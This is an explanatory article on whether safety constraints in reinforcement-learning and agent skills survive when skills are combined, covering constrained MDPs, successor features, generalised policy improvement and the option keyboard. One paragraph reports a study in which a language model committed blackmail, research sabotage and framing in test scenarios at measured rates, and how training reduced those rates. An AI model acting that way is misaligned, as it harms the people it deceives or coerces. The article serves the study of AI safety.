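# Does Caution Learned in One Skill Carry Over When Skills Are Recombined?

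## What is a cautious skill, and what does recombining skills mean?

In research on machines that learn to act, a skill is a way of behaving that a system has learned for one purpose and keeps for reuse. A robot might have one skill for carrying a full cup without spilling and another for crossing a busy room without bumping into anyone. Each skill is cautious in the sense that it avoids a particular danger. Engineers prefer to recombine such skills than to train every new behaviour from scratch, so they might combine these two to have the robot bring a coffee across the room. It is an open question whether the combined behaviour is also cautious, both for robots and simulated agents and, more recently, for software agents that run on language models.

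Holding a cup steady while walking is a real engineering problem. In *Hold My Beer*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how much a humanoid robot's hand shakes. Under the default controller of the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, the hand accelerated at around 5 m/s² on average even when the robot was stepping on the spot, more than ten times the human figure. Training a single controller to walk and keep the hand steady was difficult because walking requires the body to move, while steadying the hand requires it to stay as still as possible. The hand shook more when the training signal favoured walking, and the robot sometimes fell when it favoured the hand. Li and colleagues did better with two controllers, one sending 100 commands a second to the arms and the other sending 50 a second to the legs and waist. This reduced the hand's acceleration to below 2 m/s² in a range of movements.

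They trained the two halves together, though, which isn't possible when reusing skills that were already trained separately. *SteadyTray* (2026) comes closer to reuse. It starts with a walking controller trained beforehand and adds a learned correction that steadies a tray and its load. The controller still needed this additional training before it could do the combined job.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

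Much of the work on such skills uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent (the robot or program that acts) learns from numerical rewards. At each moment the agent is in a state, which for the coffee robot would include its position, the tilt of the cup and where people are. The agent takes an action, such as a set of motor commands, and then receives a reward r, a number that the designer sets high when things go well. A policy, written π, is the rule that picks an action in each state, and a learned skill is a policy that someone trained for one purpose and kept.

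Training aims at the total of these rewards over time. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the usual definition of the return, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example, γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 contributes 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, which gives the quicker route a slightly higher score. Because the world is partly random, learning methods use the expected return, which is the average return over many runs.

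The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. If "wait" has a value of 7 and "go" has a value of 5 for a robot at a crowded doorway, waiting is the better choice. Successor features and generalised policy improvement, two tools for reusing old skills on new tasks, depend on action values. These values assume that the robot keeps following $\pi$, so the 7 may be wrong if it switches to a different skill a second later.

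### Where caution can sit in a skill

Two robots can keep equally clear of people for different reasons, and the difference shows when someone reuses the skill. For example, suppose a robot has two routes for its coffee trips. The numbers here are invented and assume no discounting. The direct route through the crowd has an expected return of 10 and an average of 0.3 bumps per trip. The route round the edge of the room has an expected return of 8 and an average of 0.05 bumps.

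The simplest arrangement is a penalty inside the reward. The designer gives each bump a cost c and sets a price λ for it:

$$r_\lambda(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, c(s,a)$$

At λ = 10, the direct route scores 10 − 3 = 7 and the edge route scores 8 − 0.5 = 7.5, so the trained robot takes the edge route. A penalty survives recombination if the combined skill still weighs bumps against reward with the same λ. This is a weak kind of survival, because the same penalty may be too small for a new task. If the reward for the coffee doubles, the routes earn 20 and 16 before the penalty and score 17 and 15.5 after it, so the robot goes through the crowd. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) notes more generally that subtracting a weighted penalty from the reward requires tuning and does not guarantee that any particular limit holds.

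A safety limit keeps the cost out of the reward altogether. The constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman set out in 1999, asks for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected cost stays under a cap d:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

With a cap of 0.1 bumps per trip, the robot cannot take the direct route every time, however large the reward for the coffee. Caution survives recombination if the combined skill's expected cost on the new task is still at most d. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features*, prefer this kind of limit for reusing skills because it separates a task's goal from its safety requirements. They also warn that applying generalised policy improvement naively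 does not guarantee that the new policy will respect the limit.

Penalties and limits are closely related. Many training algorithms enforce a limit by searching for the right penalty weight λ, raising it while the agent exceeds the limit d and lowering it when the agent is below the limit. The right λ depends on the task. In the coffee example, the edge route becomes the better choice at λ = 8, but doubling the reward raises that threshold to λ = 16.

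A limit on an average also lets a policy take some risks. Under the cap of 0.1, the best policy in the example randomly takes the crowded route on one trip in five, which averages exactly 0.1 bumps per trip and raises the return from 8 to 8.4. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes such guarantees as statistical, since individual violations can still occur. Where a single violation would be ruinous, as with too much torque in a robot's joint, designers can impose the cap at every step instead. Kushwaha and colleagues regard this as significantly harder to handle, and many systems enforce it with a separate filter outside the policy.

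Caution can also take the form of an aversion to variable outcomes. A common way to write it subtracts the variance of the return, a measure of its spread, from the mean:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[G] - \beta\,\mathrm{Var}_\pi[G]$$

Suppose a shortcut over a wet floor returns 10 nine times in ten and −5 the other time, when the robot slips. Its mean return of 8.5 is higher than that of a dry route that always returns 8. But its variance is 20.25, so subtracting β = 0.1 times the variance lowers its score to about 6.5, and the dry route scores higher. Other versions cap the variance, or cap the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases (the conditional value at risk). This caution carries over if the combined skill trades average return for lower variance at the same rate, or stays under the same cap, measured over the whole task. Checking each skill separately is not enough, because if slips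 and spills tend to happen on the same trips, the combined task's variance is larger than the sum of the two separate variances.

Even a well-designed reward cannot, in general, replace the other forms. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proved that ordinary reward functions, which give a single number based on the current step, cannot express most risk-sensitive tasks or most tasks with several objectives.

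Finally, a cautious skill often has no explicit term for danger. A policy trained to copy a careful driver keeps its distance because the driver did, so there is no formula that a designer could carry over to a new task. The only way to test whether the caution carries over is to put the combined skill in situations where the old skill was careful and count how often it is still careful.

Habits of this sort can be narrow. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained the language model Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant passes up an unethical shortcut. They tested it on similar scenarios involving blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. The average rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. Training on transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned openly about its ethics and values lowered the rate to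 about 3%. These tests didn't combine skills, so they are only indirect evidence, but they give some reason to expect bare habit to be the most fragile of the four forms.

### Learned skills and agent skills

People who build language-model agents have come to use "skill" for something closer to a folder. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a directory of written instructions, often with scripts and reference files. A skill for handling PDF documents, for example, contains general guidance, a separate file on filling in forms, and a program that extracts form fields. The agent starts with only the name and description of each installed skill and reads the rest when a task calls for it. Such a skill works through the prompt (the text the model receives) and doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

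The two senses of "skill" share a basic structure. Reinforcement learning has long used options, which are skills with a rule for where they may start, a policy, and a rule for when they stop. *SoK* (Jiang, Li et al., 2026) defines an agent skill by the same three parts plus an interface, which consists of a name, inputs and outputs and lets an agent or another skill call it. In this definition, the policy can be text, code or a trained controller.

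A learned skill may have a cost function and a cap attached to it, but an agent skill stored as a folder typically has neither. Its caution comes instead from written instructions such as "ask before deleting", checks in its code, and any habits the model learned in training.

### Ways to recombine skills

There are at least five ways to put skills together.

- Blending mixes several skills in a single moment. Gigliotti, Maiorana and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Composition for Legged Robot Reinforcement Learning*, combined a walking skill with a kicking skill on a humanoid robot by weighting their motor commands. The weights began at about 98 to 2 in favour of walking, and training shifted them towards kicking only when the robot was near the ball. The option keyboard, which mixes the aims of skills where this robot mixed their commands, also belongs here.
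- Joining by logic builds a skill from "and", "or" and "not": reach the table and do not touch the wet floor.
- Running in sequence gives one skill full control until another takes over. The weak point is the handover, since the outgoing skill may leave the robot in a state from which the incoming one cannot succeed. A robot can stop dead between skills to avoid this, at the price of throwing away its momentum.
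- Merging weights applies to neural networks. Someone adds or averages the stored numbers of two trained networks to produce one network, and afterwards there are no separate skills left to switch between.
- Loading several agent skills puts their instructions in front of one model. In an example from *Generative Skill Composition for LLM Agents* (2026), the model chooses a short ordered list from a library of 196 skills, and the full instructions for those skills go into the agent's prompt.

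Recombining skills is a different problem from moving one skill to a new environment. When a walking skill trained on carpet is used on ice, only the floor has changed. Recombination changes the behaviour, so it can fail even on the same carpet among the same people.

A single agent given a task it never trained on falls between these two cases. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, trained agents to copy either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. They measured error as how far the agents' actions strayed from the teacher's, which is not the same as counting accidents. For a simulated quadcopter flying to targets it had seen in training, the error was 0.61 with a teacher that avoided banned regions and 0.33 with one that ignored them. For new targets, the errors were about 145 and 25. A language-model agent handling customer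 records showed a smaller gap in the same direction, with errors of 16.5 and 15.8 on familiar tasks and 25.9 and 16.9 on new ones. Slutzky and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the safe way of doing a task depending on the task's details in a more complicated way than the way that ignores safety. A combined task is usually also a new task, so this difficulty adds to any that recombination causes.

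### Safe parts and a safe whole

A safety test of a skill is always a test in some setting, and the skill itself helps to determine what that setting contains. The expected cost of a policy is a sum over states and actions:

$$J_c(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} x_\pi(s,a)\, c(s,a)$$

Here $x_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected (discounted) number of times that the policy takes action a in state s. A walking skill may pass its test because it never leans far enough to fall. If it is combined with a skill that reaches for a cup, the robot may often lean that far. The cost assigned to a fall hasn't changed, but the robot now visits different states, and each skill was tested only in the states it visits on its own. Those tests therefore don't establish that the combination is safe.

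For blends in particular, Gigliotti and colleagues say that determining where a combination can be trusted is an open problem. Two skills that each handle a state adequately may handle it badly once merged. The risk is greater when both drive the same joints, because together they can issue a command that neither would have issued alone.

The same gap appears in a crowded room, with obstacles in place of skills. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a robot learns which positions are safe with respect to one obstacle, then combines these judgements for several obstacles. The robot may be able to evade each obstacle on its own and still end up where several together block every way out.

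*Runaway Reaction* (2026) states the distinction as a theorem for agent skills. It treats a skill as a set of capabilities and counts every order in which an agent could use some or all of them. A skill with two capabilities allows four arrangements: each alone, and the pair in either order. Two such skills combined, with four different capabilities between them, allow 64. Inspecting the skills separately covers eight of these and leaves 56 unchecked, though most of those may be harmless or pointless.

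The converse of the theorem also holds for skills that an agent merely has available. If the combination is safe, each part must be safe, because every arrangement open to a part is also open to the whole. The converse fails for blended motor skills, since a walking skill that would run people down by itself can become safe once an avoidance skill corrects its steering.

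## How do successor features and the option keyboard combine skills without new training?

Successor features let an agent work out how well an existing skill would do on a new task by multiplying and adding stored numbers, without running the skill again. The agent can then compare several existing skills in each state and take the action with the highest score. The idea builds on Peter Dayan's 1993 successor representation, which predicts how often an agent will visit each state. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) extended it from states to features of any kind and added a rule for choosing among skills. The method assumes that only the reward changes between tasks, so the room, the robot and the people in it must behave as before.

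### Scoring an old skill on a new task

The first step is to write the reward as a weighted sum. A vector φ of features describes what happens in a single step, and a vector w of weights sets a price on each feature:

$$r_w(s,a,s') = \phi(s,a,s') \cdot w = \sum_i w_i\, \phi_i(s,a,s')$$

Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, suggest treating features as notable events that the agent may want to bring about or avoid. Suppose one feature is 1 whenever the agent reaches a goal and another is 1 whenever it enters a hazard. A new task is a new choice of weights for these features. For example, weights of (1, −3) give a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and −3 for entering a hazard.

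The second step is to predict the features instead of the reward. The successor features ψ of a policy π are the expected discounted totals of each feature if the agent takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards:

$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \phi_t \;\Big|\; s_0=s,\, a_0=a\Big]$$

With γ = 0.9, a skill that is certain to enter a hazard now and another two steps later has a hazard total of 1 + 0.81 = 1.81. This is the same kind of quantity that a safety limit caps. An agent can learn ψ with the algorithms it already uses for action values, because ψ obeys the same recursion with features in place of rewards:

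$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(s,a,s') + \gamma\, \psi^\pi(s',\pi(s'))\big]$$

The third step is generalised policy evaluation (GPE). The weights are the same at every step, so they can move outside the expectation:

$$Q^\pi_w(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi_t \cdot w\Big] = \psi^\pi(s,a)\cdot w$$

A skill's value on any task that these features can describe is therefore a single product. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, compare this kind of method to caching. Using stored predictions takes much less computation than simulating the future, but they can be used to evaluate skills only on certain tasks. If the features did not count spills when the skills were learned, no choice of weights can penalize spilling.

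With finitely many states, one feature for every possible transition could in principle represent any reward function, but 100 states and 4 actions would already require 40,000 features. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues propose using the rewards of earlier tasks as features instead, which makes each component of ψ an ordinary action value. These features can combine goals and hazards. If the only earlier task rewarded goals minus three times hazards, a new task can't change the hazard penalty alone. A second earlier task with a different hazard penalty would be enough to separate them.

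### Choosing among several skills

Generalised policy improvement (GPI) gives each action the highest score that any source skill assigns to it, then takes the action with the best of these:

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \, \max_i \; \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)\cdot w$$

Here is an example for one state with two source skills and weights (1, −3).

| Source skill | Action | ψ (goals, hazards) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
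| Skill 1 | left | (4, 1) | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| Skill 1 | right | (3, 0) | 3 − 0 = 3 |
| Skill 2 | left | (6, 2) | 6 − 6 = 0 |
| Skill 2 | right | (2, 0) | 2 − 0 = 2 |

The best score for left is 1 and the best for right is 3, so the combined skill goes right. If skill 2 had learned only to reach goals, it would have gone left by itself, since 6 goals are better than 2. In that case the combined skill is more careful than skill 2, although a low enough hazard weight would make it go left too.

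The score of 3 assumes that the agent goes right and then keeps following skill 1. In fact it compares all the scores again in the next state and may switch to skill 2. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues proved that this switching does no harm to the expected return. If every estimated score is within ε of the true one, the combined skill satisfies

$$Q^\pi(s,a) \;\ge\; \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a) - \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

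To see why, first assume that the scores are exact and the agent can reconsider only once. After taking an action, it picks the action and skill with the highest score in the next state, and must then keep to that skill. It can choose to continue with the skill it already had, so the chance to reconsider can't lower its expected return. The same argument applies to each further chance. The combined skill is the limit of this process, in which the agent reconsiders at every step.

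Errors weaken the guarantee because the agent may overrate a poor action by ε and underrate a good one by ε, and so lose up to 2ε at a single choice. Adding these losses over all future steps, with discounting, gives a worst-case total of 2ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.1, the total is 4. In the example, the combined skill's guaranteed value after going right would then be only 3 − 4 = −1.

The guarantee applies only to the weighted total, not to individual hazards, so a combined skill can exceed a safety limit that all its source skills stay within. The scores are also averages, which don't show how much outcomes vary. Risk-aware versions of the method are meant to account for this variation.

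A second theorem compares the combined skill with the best possible policy for the new task. If each source skill is optimal for its own weights $w_j$, the shortfall is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max}\, \min_j \lVert w - w_j\rVert + \varepsilon\Big)$$

where $\phi_{\max}$ is the greatest length of the feature vector. Suppose the closest source skill learned with a hazard price of 2 and the new task sets it at 3. If no step both reaches a goal and enters a hazard, $\phi_{\max}$ is 1, and with γ = 0.95 the bound is 40 even when the scores are exact. That is too loose to serve as a safety check. It does suggest stocking a skill library with skills trained at hazard prices close to those that new tasks will use.

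The 2018 paper extended this bound to rewards that the features can't fully express by adding a term for the largest mismatch on any one step. If the features leave out a danger with a penalty of 3, this term can add as much as 3 × 40 = 120 to the bound in the same example.

GPI doesn't depend on successor features, as *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) points out. Any method of evaluating the old policies on the new task would work, but successor features make it possible with little computation.

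In the first experiments, Barreto, Dabney and colleagues put a simulated agent in four rooms containing 12 objects of three classes. They drew a reward between −1 and 1 for each class and redrew it every 20,000 steps, for 250 tasks, so an object worth collecting in one task might be worth avoiding in the next. The agent's average return was more than double that of another method that also reused old policies. That method's return was about twice that of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns action values from experience. These returns sum the rewards from good and bad objects, so they don't show how often the agent hit something it should have avoided.

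### How the option keyboard works

With fixed weights, an agent pursues the same mixture of aims throughout. *The Option Keyboard* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2021) lets the mixture change along the way. The keyboard image comes from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who compared an agent's choices to a piano keyboard. In this comparison, a conventional agent plays one key at a time and holds each note for one step, whereas music needs chords and notes of any length.

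Barreto and colleagues argue that mixing the aims of skills is more robust than mixing their commands. For example, if one skill grasps a cup from the left and another from the right, averaging their commands could drive the hand into the cup, even though both skills have the same aim.

Each key is an option, which the keyboard represents by an extended cumulant e. An ordinary cumulant gives a number to each step. An extended cumulant can also depend on the history h, meaning everything that has happened since the option began, and it gives a number to one extra, fictitious action τ that ends the option. This number is a bonus for stopping. The option stops when the bonus is larger than anything it can expect from carrying on:

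$$e(h,\tau) > \max_{a \ne \tau} Q_e(h,a)$$

One signal therefore determines where the option may start, how it acts and when it stops. Barreto and colleagues proved that such a signal can represent any option that makes its choices without randomness.

The training happens before any combining. For d cumulants, the agent learns d options and evaluates each option under every cumulant, which gives a d × d grid of value functions. If one cumulant counts deliveries and another subtracts 1 for each bump, the grid includes an estimate of how many bumps the delivery skill causes, even though that skill never learned to avoid them. Afterwards, any weights w define a combined cumulant, and the agent can evaluate each existing option $\omega_j$ under it immediately:

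$$e = \sum_i w_i e_i, \qquad Q_e^{\omega_j}(h,a) = \sum_i w_i\, Q_{e_i}^{\omega_j}(h,a)$$

GPI then picks the best action, with τ among the choices.

The weights also apply to the stopping bonuses, so a combination of skills can cancel a cautious stop. Suppose a carrying skill gets a bonus of 1 for stopping when someone steps in front of the robot, and its expected return from continuing is at most 0.5. Used alone, it stops the robot. Suppose a delivery skill gets no bonus for stopping there, has an expected return of 2 from continuing, and earns nothing under the carrying skill's cumulant. With weights (1, 1), stopping scores 1 and continuing scores 2, so the robot keeps walking.

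A second learner, called the player, chooses the weights. It passes a weight vector to the keyboard, waits until the keyboard selects τ, receives the reward collected in the meantime and chooses again. Because the weights can change with each choice, the task's reward no longer has to be a weighted sum of the cumulants. But the designer no longer sets the penalty for a hazard directly. The player sets it, based on what it learns from the task's reward. If that reward doesn't depend on bumps, nothing discourages the player from giving them a weight of zero.

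A weighted sum also can't express a strict "and". If one cumulant is 1 for reaching the table and another is 1 for staying dry, positive weights still give partial credit for reaching the table wet.

### Actions that no source skill would take

A combined skill can do more than switch between its sources. Suppose skill A collects red tokens, skill B collects blue ones, and the agent can go left, straight on or right. These are the expected totals of red and blue tokens for each first step:

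| Action | Skill A | Skill B | Best score with weights (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | (10, 0) | (3, 2) | 10 |
| straight on | (8, 7) | (7, 8) | 15 |
| right | (2, 3) | (0, 10) | 10 |

Skill A alone goes left, because that gives the most red tokens, and skill B alone goes right. The combined skill goes straight on.

Combining the skills is useful because it produces a compromise that neither would produce alone. But if there is a hazard straight ahead that the features don't measure, testing the two skills separately would not have revealed it.

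The scores may also be least reliable for such actions, because the agent took them only when exploring while it trained each source skill. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues warned in 2016 that an overestimated score may decide what the agent does. In their experiments, they kept updating the successor features of whichever skill had the highest score.

### The foraging and walking experiments

Barreto, Borsa and colleagues first tested the keyboard on a resource-management task. An agent moved around a 12 × 12 grid and ate three kinds of food, which contained one unit of the first nutrient, one unit of the second, or one of each. Its stores of both nutrients fell by 0.05 at every step. Whether eating was good or bad depended on the agent's current nutrient levels. In one scenario, a unit of the second nutrient was worth 5 while the agent's level of it was between 5 and 15, and −1 outside that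 range.

The keyboard had two cumulants, one for each nutrient, and so four value functions. It trained for 5 million steps, though Barreto and colleagues judged that a tenth of that would have been enough. The player chose among eight weight vectors, which gave each nutrient a weight of −1, 0 or 1 and excluded (0, 0). The researchers compared this player with a Q-learning agent that chose single moves and a player limited to the two original options. Over 10 runs, the player with combined options did well in both scenarios, while each of the other two agents outperformed the other in one scenario.

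Simpler versions of the task come closest to a test of caution. In one, the first nutrient was always good and the second always bad. The original options could only seek food, so a player limited to them couldn't avoid unwanted items in its path. Adding the combination (1, −1) raised its return considerably. In another version, both nutrients became harmful above a threshold. The player with only the original options did very poorly because all of them led it to eat more. Adding any one of the three combinations with a negative weight helped substantially, but adding (1, 1) didn't.

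In these tests, avoidance came from putting a negative weight on something the source skills had learned to predict. It didn't carry over from the skills themselves, because neither had any. This is encouraging for designers who know which dangers to count. However, the results are again reported as returns rather than as counts of harmful items eaten.

The second experiment used a simulated four-legged robot with eight motorised joints in a square arena. The robot earned a reward of 1 each time it reached a target, after which both moved to new random places. Barreto and colleagues trained three eight-step options for walking in directions 120 degrees apart. Velocity in any direction is a weighted sum of sideways and forward velocity, so each option needed only two value functions. They trained the keyboard for 10 million steps.

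Barreto and colleagues compared players that could choose among 4, 6 or 8 evenly spaced directions, or any direction, with a player limited to the three original options and an agent that set joint torques directly. The agent that set torques directly had great difficulty because it needed a long run of lucky actions to reach any target. Using the three options sped up learning, even counting the time spent training them, and combining them gave a significant further improvement. Players with more directions to choose from learned more slowly but did better in the end. When the researchers sampled 100,000 directions, the robot mostly used an original option for directions close to the three it had trained on and combined options for those in between.

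The study also tested a simpler method that adds up the skills' values, with each skill scored only on its own cumulant, and the keyboard did better. This comparison matters for caution because the simpler method never scores a goal-seeking skill on a hazard cumulant. But the arena contained no hazards, and the study didn't report falls or collisions with the walls.

### Later versions of the keyboard

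In the original keyboard, people designed the cumulants by hand. Carvalho, Saraiva and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Behaviors with the Successor Features Keyboard*, replaced them with features that the agent discovers. During pretraining, a neural network jointly learns the features, the successor features and a weight vector for each training task. This is difficult because the successor features must predict totals of features that are still changing. Carvalho and colleagues made learning more stable by predicting a probability for each of many ranges of values instead of a single number. In a later phase, the agent learns to combine the training tasks' weights differently in different states, so it can approach an object at one moment and avoid it at another.

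They tested the system in Playroom, a simulated 3D environment that the agent sees as images, on tasks such as placing one object near another. It transferred to long tasks faster than the comparison methods, and it was the first system to transfer with successor features in a complex 3D environment without hand-designed features. Their goal was good performance early in a new task and did not include safety. Discovered features may even make caution harder to reuse. The network learns features that help predict the training rewards, so those features may not capture a danger that never affected the rewards.

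Another open problem was which source skills to train. *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates* (Alver and Precup, 2021) proposes learning a separate policy for each feature. This method assumes that the agent can control the features independently and that actions have predictable results, and neither is true in many realistic settings.

Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025) dropped both assumptions in *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard*. Their method starts with one source skill and trains a player, which here can change the weights at every step. It then identifies the tasks where the current set of skills could fall furthest short of the best possible return. If some action would do better there than any the keyboard can choose, the method trains a new source skill for one of those tasks, discards redundant skills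 and repeats.

The resulting keyboard can provably behave optimally on every task with non-negative weights that add up to 1, provided that each round of training succeeds fully. It never needs more source skills than the older approach, which stores an optimal policy for every such weighting.

Non-negative weights can still penalize hazards if the hazard feature is itself negative. Weights of (1, −3) on goals and hazards are the same as weights of (1, 3) on goals and minus hazards. Dividing these by 4 gives (0.25, 0.75), which doesn't change which policy is best.

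Alegre and colleagues ran each test with 15 random seeds. In Minecart, where a cart gathers two ores while saving fuel, their method came close to the best return with only two or three source skills. With a robot arm that moved a block, its advantage over a leading GPI-based method grew as the number of features rose from 2 to 8. The method also solved a task that no fixed weighting can describe, where an agent had to collect every item of one type before touching the other type.

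One of their tests simulates highway driving. Its three features reward speed, reward keeping to the rightmost lane and penalise lane changes, and each also includes a penalty of 10 if the car crashes. Because the task weights add up to 1, a crash lowers the reward by exactly 10 in every task, however the designer balances the three aims.

It doesn't cover the weights the player chooses inside the keyboard, which may be negative. With player weights of (0.71, −0.71, 0), the crash penalties cancel out and the keyboard ignores crashes for that step. The player's own training reward still includes the full penalty, which gives it a reason to avoid such weights in dangerous moments. It is unclear whether it does, because Alegre and colleagues reported returns but not crash rates. A fast driver that crashes slightly more often could earn the same return as a slower, safer one.

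## Why can skills that each stay within a safety limit break it when combined?

The guarantee of generalised policy improvement (GPI) covers only the return the agent uses to score its actions. If that score counts goals but not hazards, the combined skill can enter any number of hazards and still satisfy the guarantee.

The word "safe" can refer to a policy's return rather than to a safety limit. *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* (Zhao and Li, 2026) calls a way of combining policies safe if the result never earns a lower return than the best policy in the library. A robot could meet this definition by delivering more coffee, even if it also bumped into more people. A combined skill that meets it can still break a safety limit in at least four ways.

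### The score leaves out the hazard

In the earlier example with two actions, the robot went right because each hazard cost as much as three goals. Here are the same predictions scored at three different hazard prices:

| Source skill | Action | Goals, hazards | Price 3 | Price 1.2 | Price 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill 1 | left | (4, 1) | 1 | 2.8 | 4 |
| Skill 1 | right | (3, 0) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
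| Skill 2 | left | (6, 2) | 0 | 3.6 | 6 |
| Skill 2 | right | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The best score for going right is 3, whatever the penalty per hazard. Skill 2's score for going left is 6 minus twice the penalty, so the choice changes to left once the penalty falls below 1.5. If both skills learned with a penalty of 3, each would go right on its own, but the combined skill goes left because its penalty is 0. The robot still accurately predicts that going left leads to two hazards, but with no penalty, that prediction doesn't affect its choice.

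Feng and colleagues tested how the weight given to a safety penalty affects failures in a simulated four-room environment with traps. They compared ignoring the penalty (a weight of 0), adding it to the reward at a fixed weight of 1, and estimating a weight for each new task. Both fixed weights led to more failures than the estimated one.

### The combined skill takes an action that its sources avoid

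A stored action value exists even for actions that the source skill would never choose, and GPI considers all of them.

Suppose a robot carrying coffee reaches a wet patch. Going round it earns a reward of 8 with no slips. Crossing it and then following the skill carefully earns 10 with one slip. The skill was trained with a penalty of 5 per slip, so it goes round, since 8 is more than 10 − 5 = 5. If GPI scores actions by reward alone, the robot crosses, since 10 is more than 8. This can happen with a single source skill, even one that has never slipped.

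The robot also underestimates how often it will slip. When it predicts one slip, it assumes it will be careful after crossing, but at the next wet patch it compares the scores again and crosses again. On a route with five wet patches, it could slip five times without ever predicting more than one future slip.

One remedy is to allow only actions that some source skill would choose in the current state. In the left/right example, both cautious skills go right, so the robot would go right whatever the hazard penalty. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control with Successor Feature-Based Concurrent Composition* (2023) similarly picks from actions sampled from the source policies, but it does so because searching every possible action is infeasible when actions are continuous. Hazardous actions should then be rare if the sources are cautious, although a policy that acts partly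 at random may still produce one.

Lin and Brown (2026) tested this kind of restriction without GPI in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*. Their simulated users, who compared pairs of behaviours, had different goals, such as different running speeds, but all objected to the same unsafe actions. The method learned a range of skills from these comparisons and froze them. It then trained a higher-level policy to choose a skill at each step of a new task, using a reward that ignored safety.

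Across six simulated environments, two versions of the method had on average 2% and 3% of the safety cost of an agent trained on the task reward alone. Their task scores were 0.92 and 0.93, on a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a method given the true safety signal scores 1. Their relative safety costs were higher, at 7% and 17%, in a navigation task that placed hazards at random in each episode.

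This is good evidence that caution can carry over when a robot switches between skills. But switching also means the robot gives up any useful compromise that none of its source skills would choose.

### Separate budgets add up

Restricting the robot to actions from its source skills doesn't guarantee that it stays within a limit on total cost. Suppose a robot passes through two rooms, each with a shortcut that earns 5 and causes one bump, and the limit is one bump in total. Skill 1 takes only the first shortcut and skill 2 takes only the second, so each stays within the limit.

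GPI scores the choices by reward, with no discounting. In the first room, taking the shortcut scores at most 10, which is 5 now plus 5 when skill 2 takes the second shortcut. Skipping it scores at most 5. In the second room, taking the shortcut scores 5 and skipping it scores 0.

| Skill | First shortcut | Second shortcut | Reward | Bumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill 1 | taken | skipped | 5 | 1 |
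| Skill 2 | skipped | taken | 5 | 1 |
| Combined | taken | taken | 10 | 2 |

The GPI guarantee holds, since 10 is more than 5, but the combined skill breaks the limit. In each room, it does what one of its source skills does there. With ten rooms and ten such source skills, the combined skill would cause ten bumps.

Penalizing bumps doesn't solve the problem, because the best behaviour within the limit is to take exactly one shortcut. The robot takes both shortcuts if the penalty is below 5 and neither if it is above 5.

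Checking the predicted number of bumps in each room can fail too. In the first room, the prediction is one bump if the robot takes the shortcut and then follows skill 1, so the shortcut passes the check. In the second room, the other shortcut also passes, because the prediction counts only bumps from there on and is again one. The robot has to keep track of how much of its budget it has already used.

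The exception is a limit of zero, because zeros don't add up. Lin and Brown proved that if no skill ever takes an unsafe action, no sequence of switches between those skills does either. For imperfect skills, they gave an upper bound on the expected number of violations:

$$N \le \frac{m\,\delta}{K}$$

Here m is the number of skills used in one run, δ is the largest gap between any skill's expected score and the best possible score, and K is the penalty for a violation. In the worst case, the whole gap comes from violations. If δ is 5 and K is 100, then on average one skill causes at most 0.05 violations, and a run that uses four skills causes at most 0.2.

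### The combined skill reaches states that its sources never visited

These results assume that each skill is equally safe in every state where it takes over. Suppose one skill carries a full cup slowly and another crosses the room quickly with empty hands. A combination of the two might cross the room quickly with a full cup, which neither skill has done. The stored predictions for that state are guesses based on other states.

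Suppose the robot predicts that rushing will produce 4 goals and 0.2 spills, when the true number of spills is 2. With weights of 1 for goals and −3 for spills, rushing scores 4 − 0.6 = 3.4, although its true value is 4 − 6 = −2. The robot will choose rushing over a safe action worth 3.

Barreto and colleagues' original theorem allows for errors of up to ε, but ε must cover every state and action, including those that never occurred under the source skills. The error in this example is 5.4, so with γ = 0.95 the theorem guarantees only that the loss is at most 2 × 5.4/0.05 = 216, a bound too loose to be useful here.

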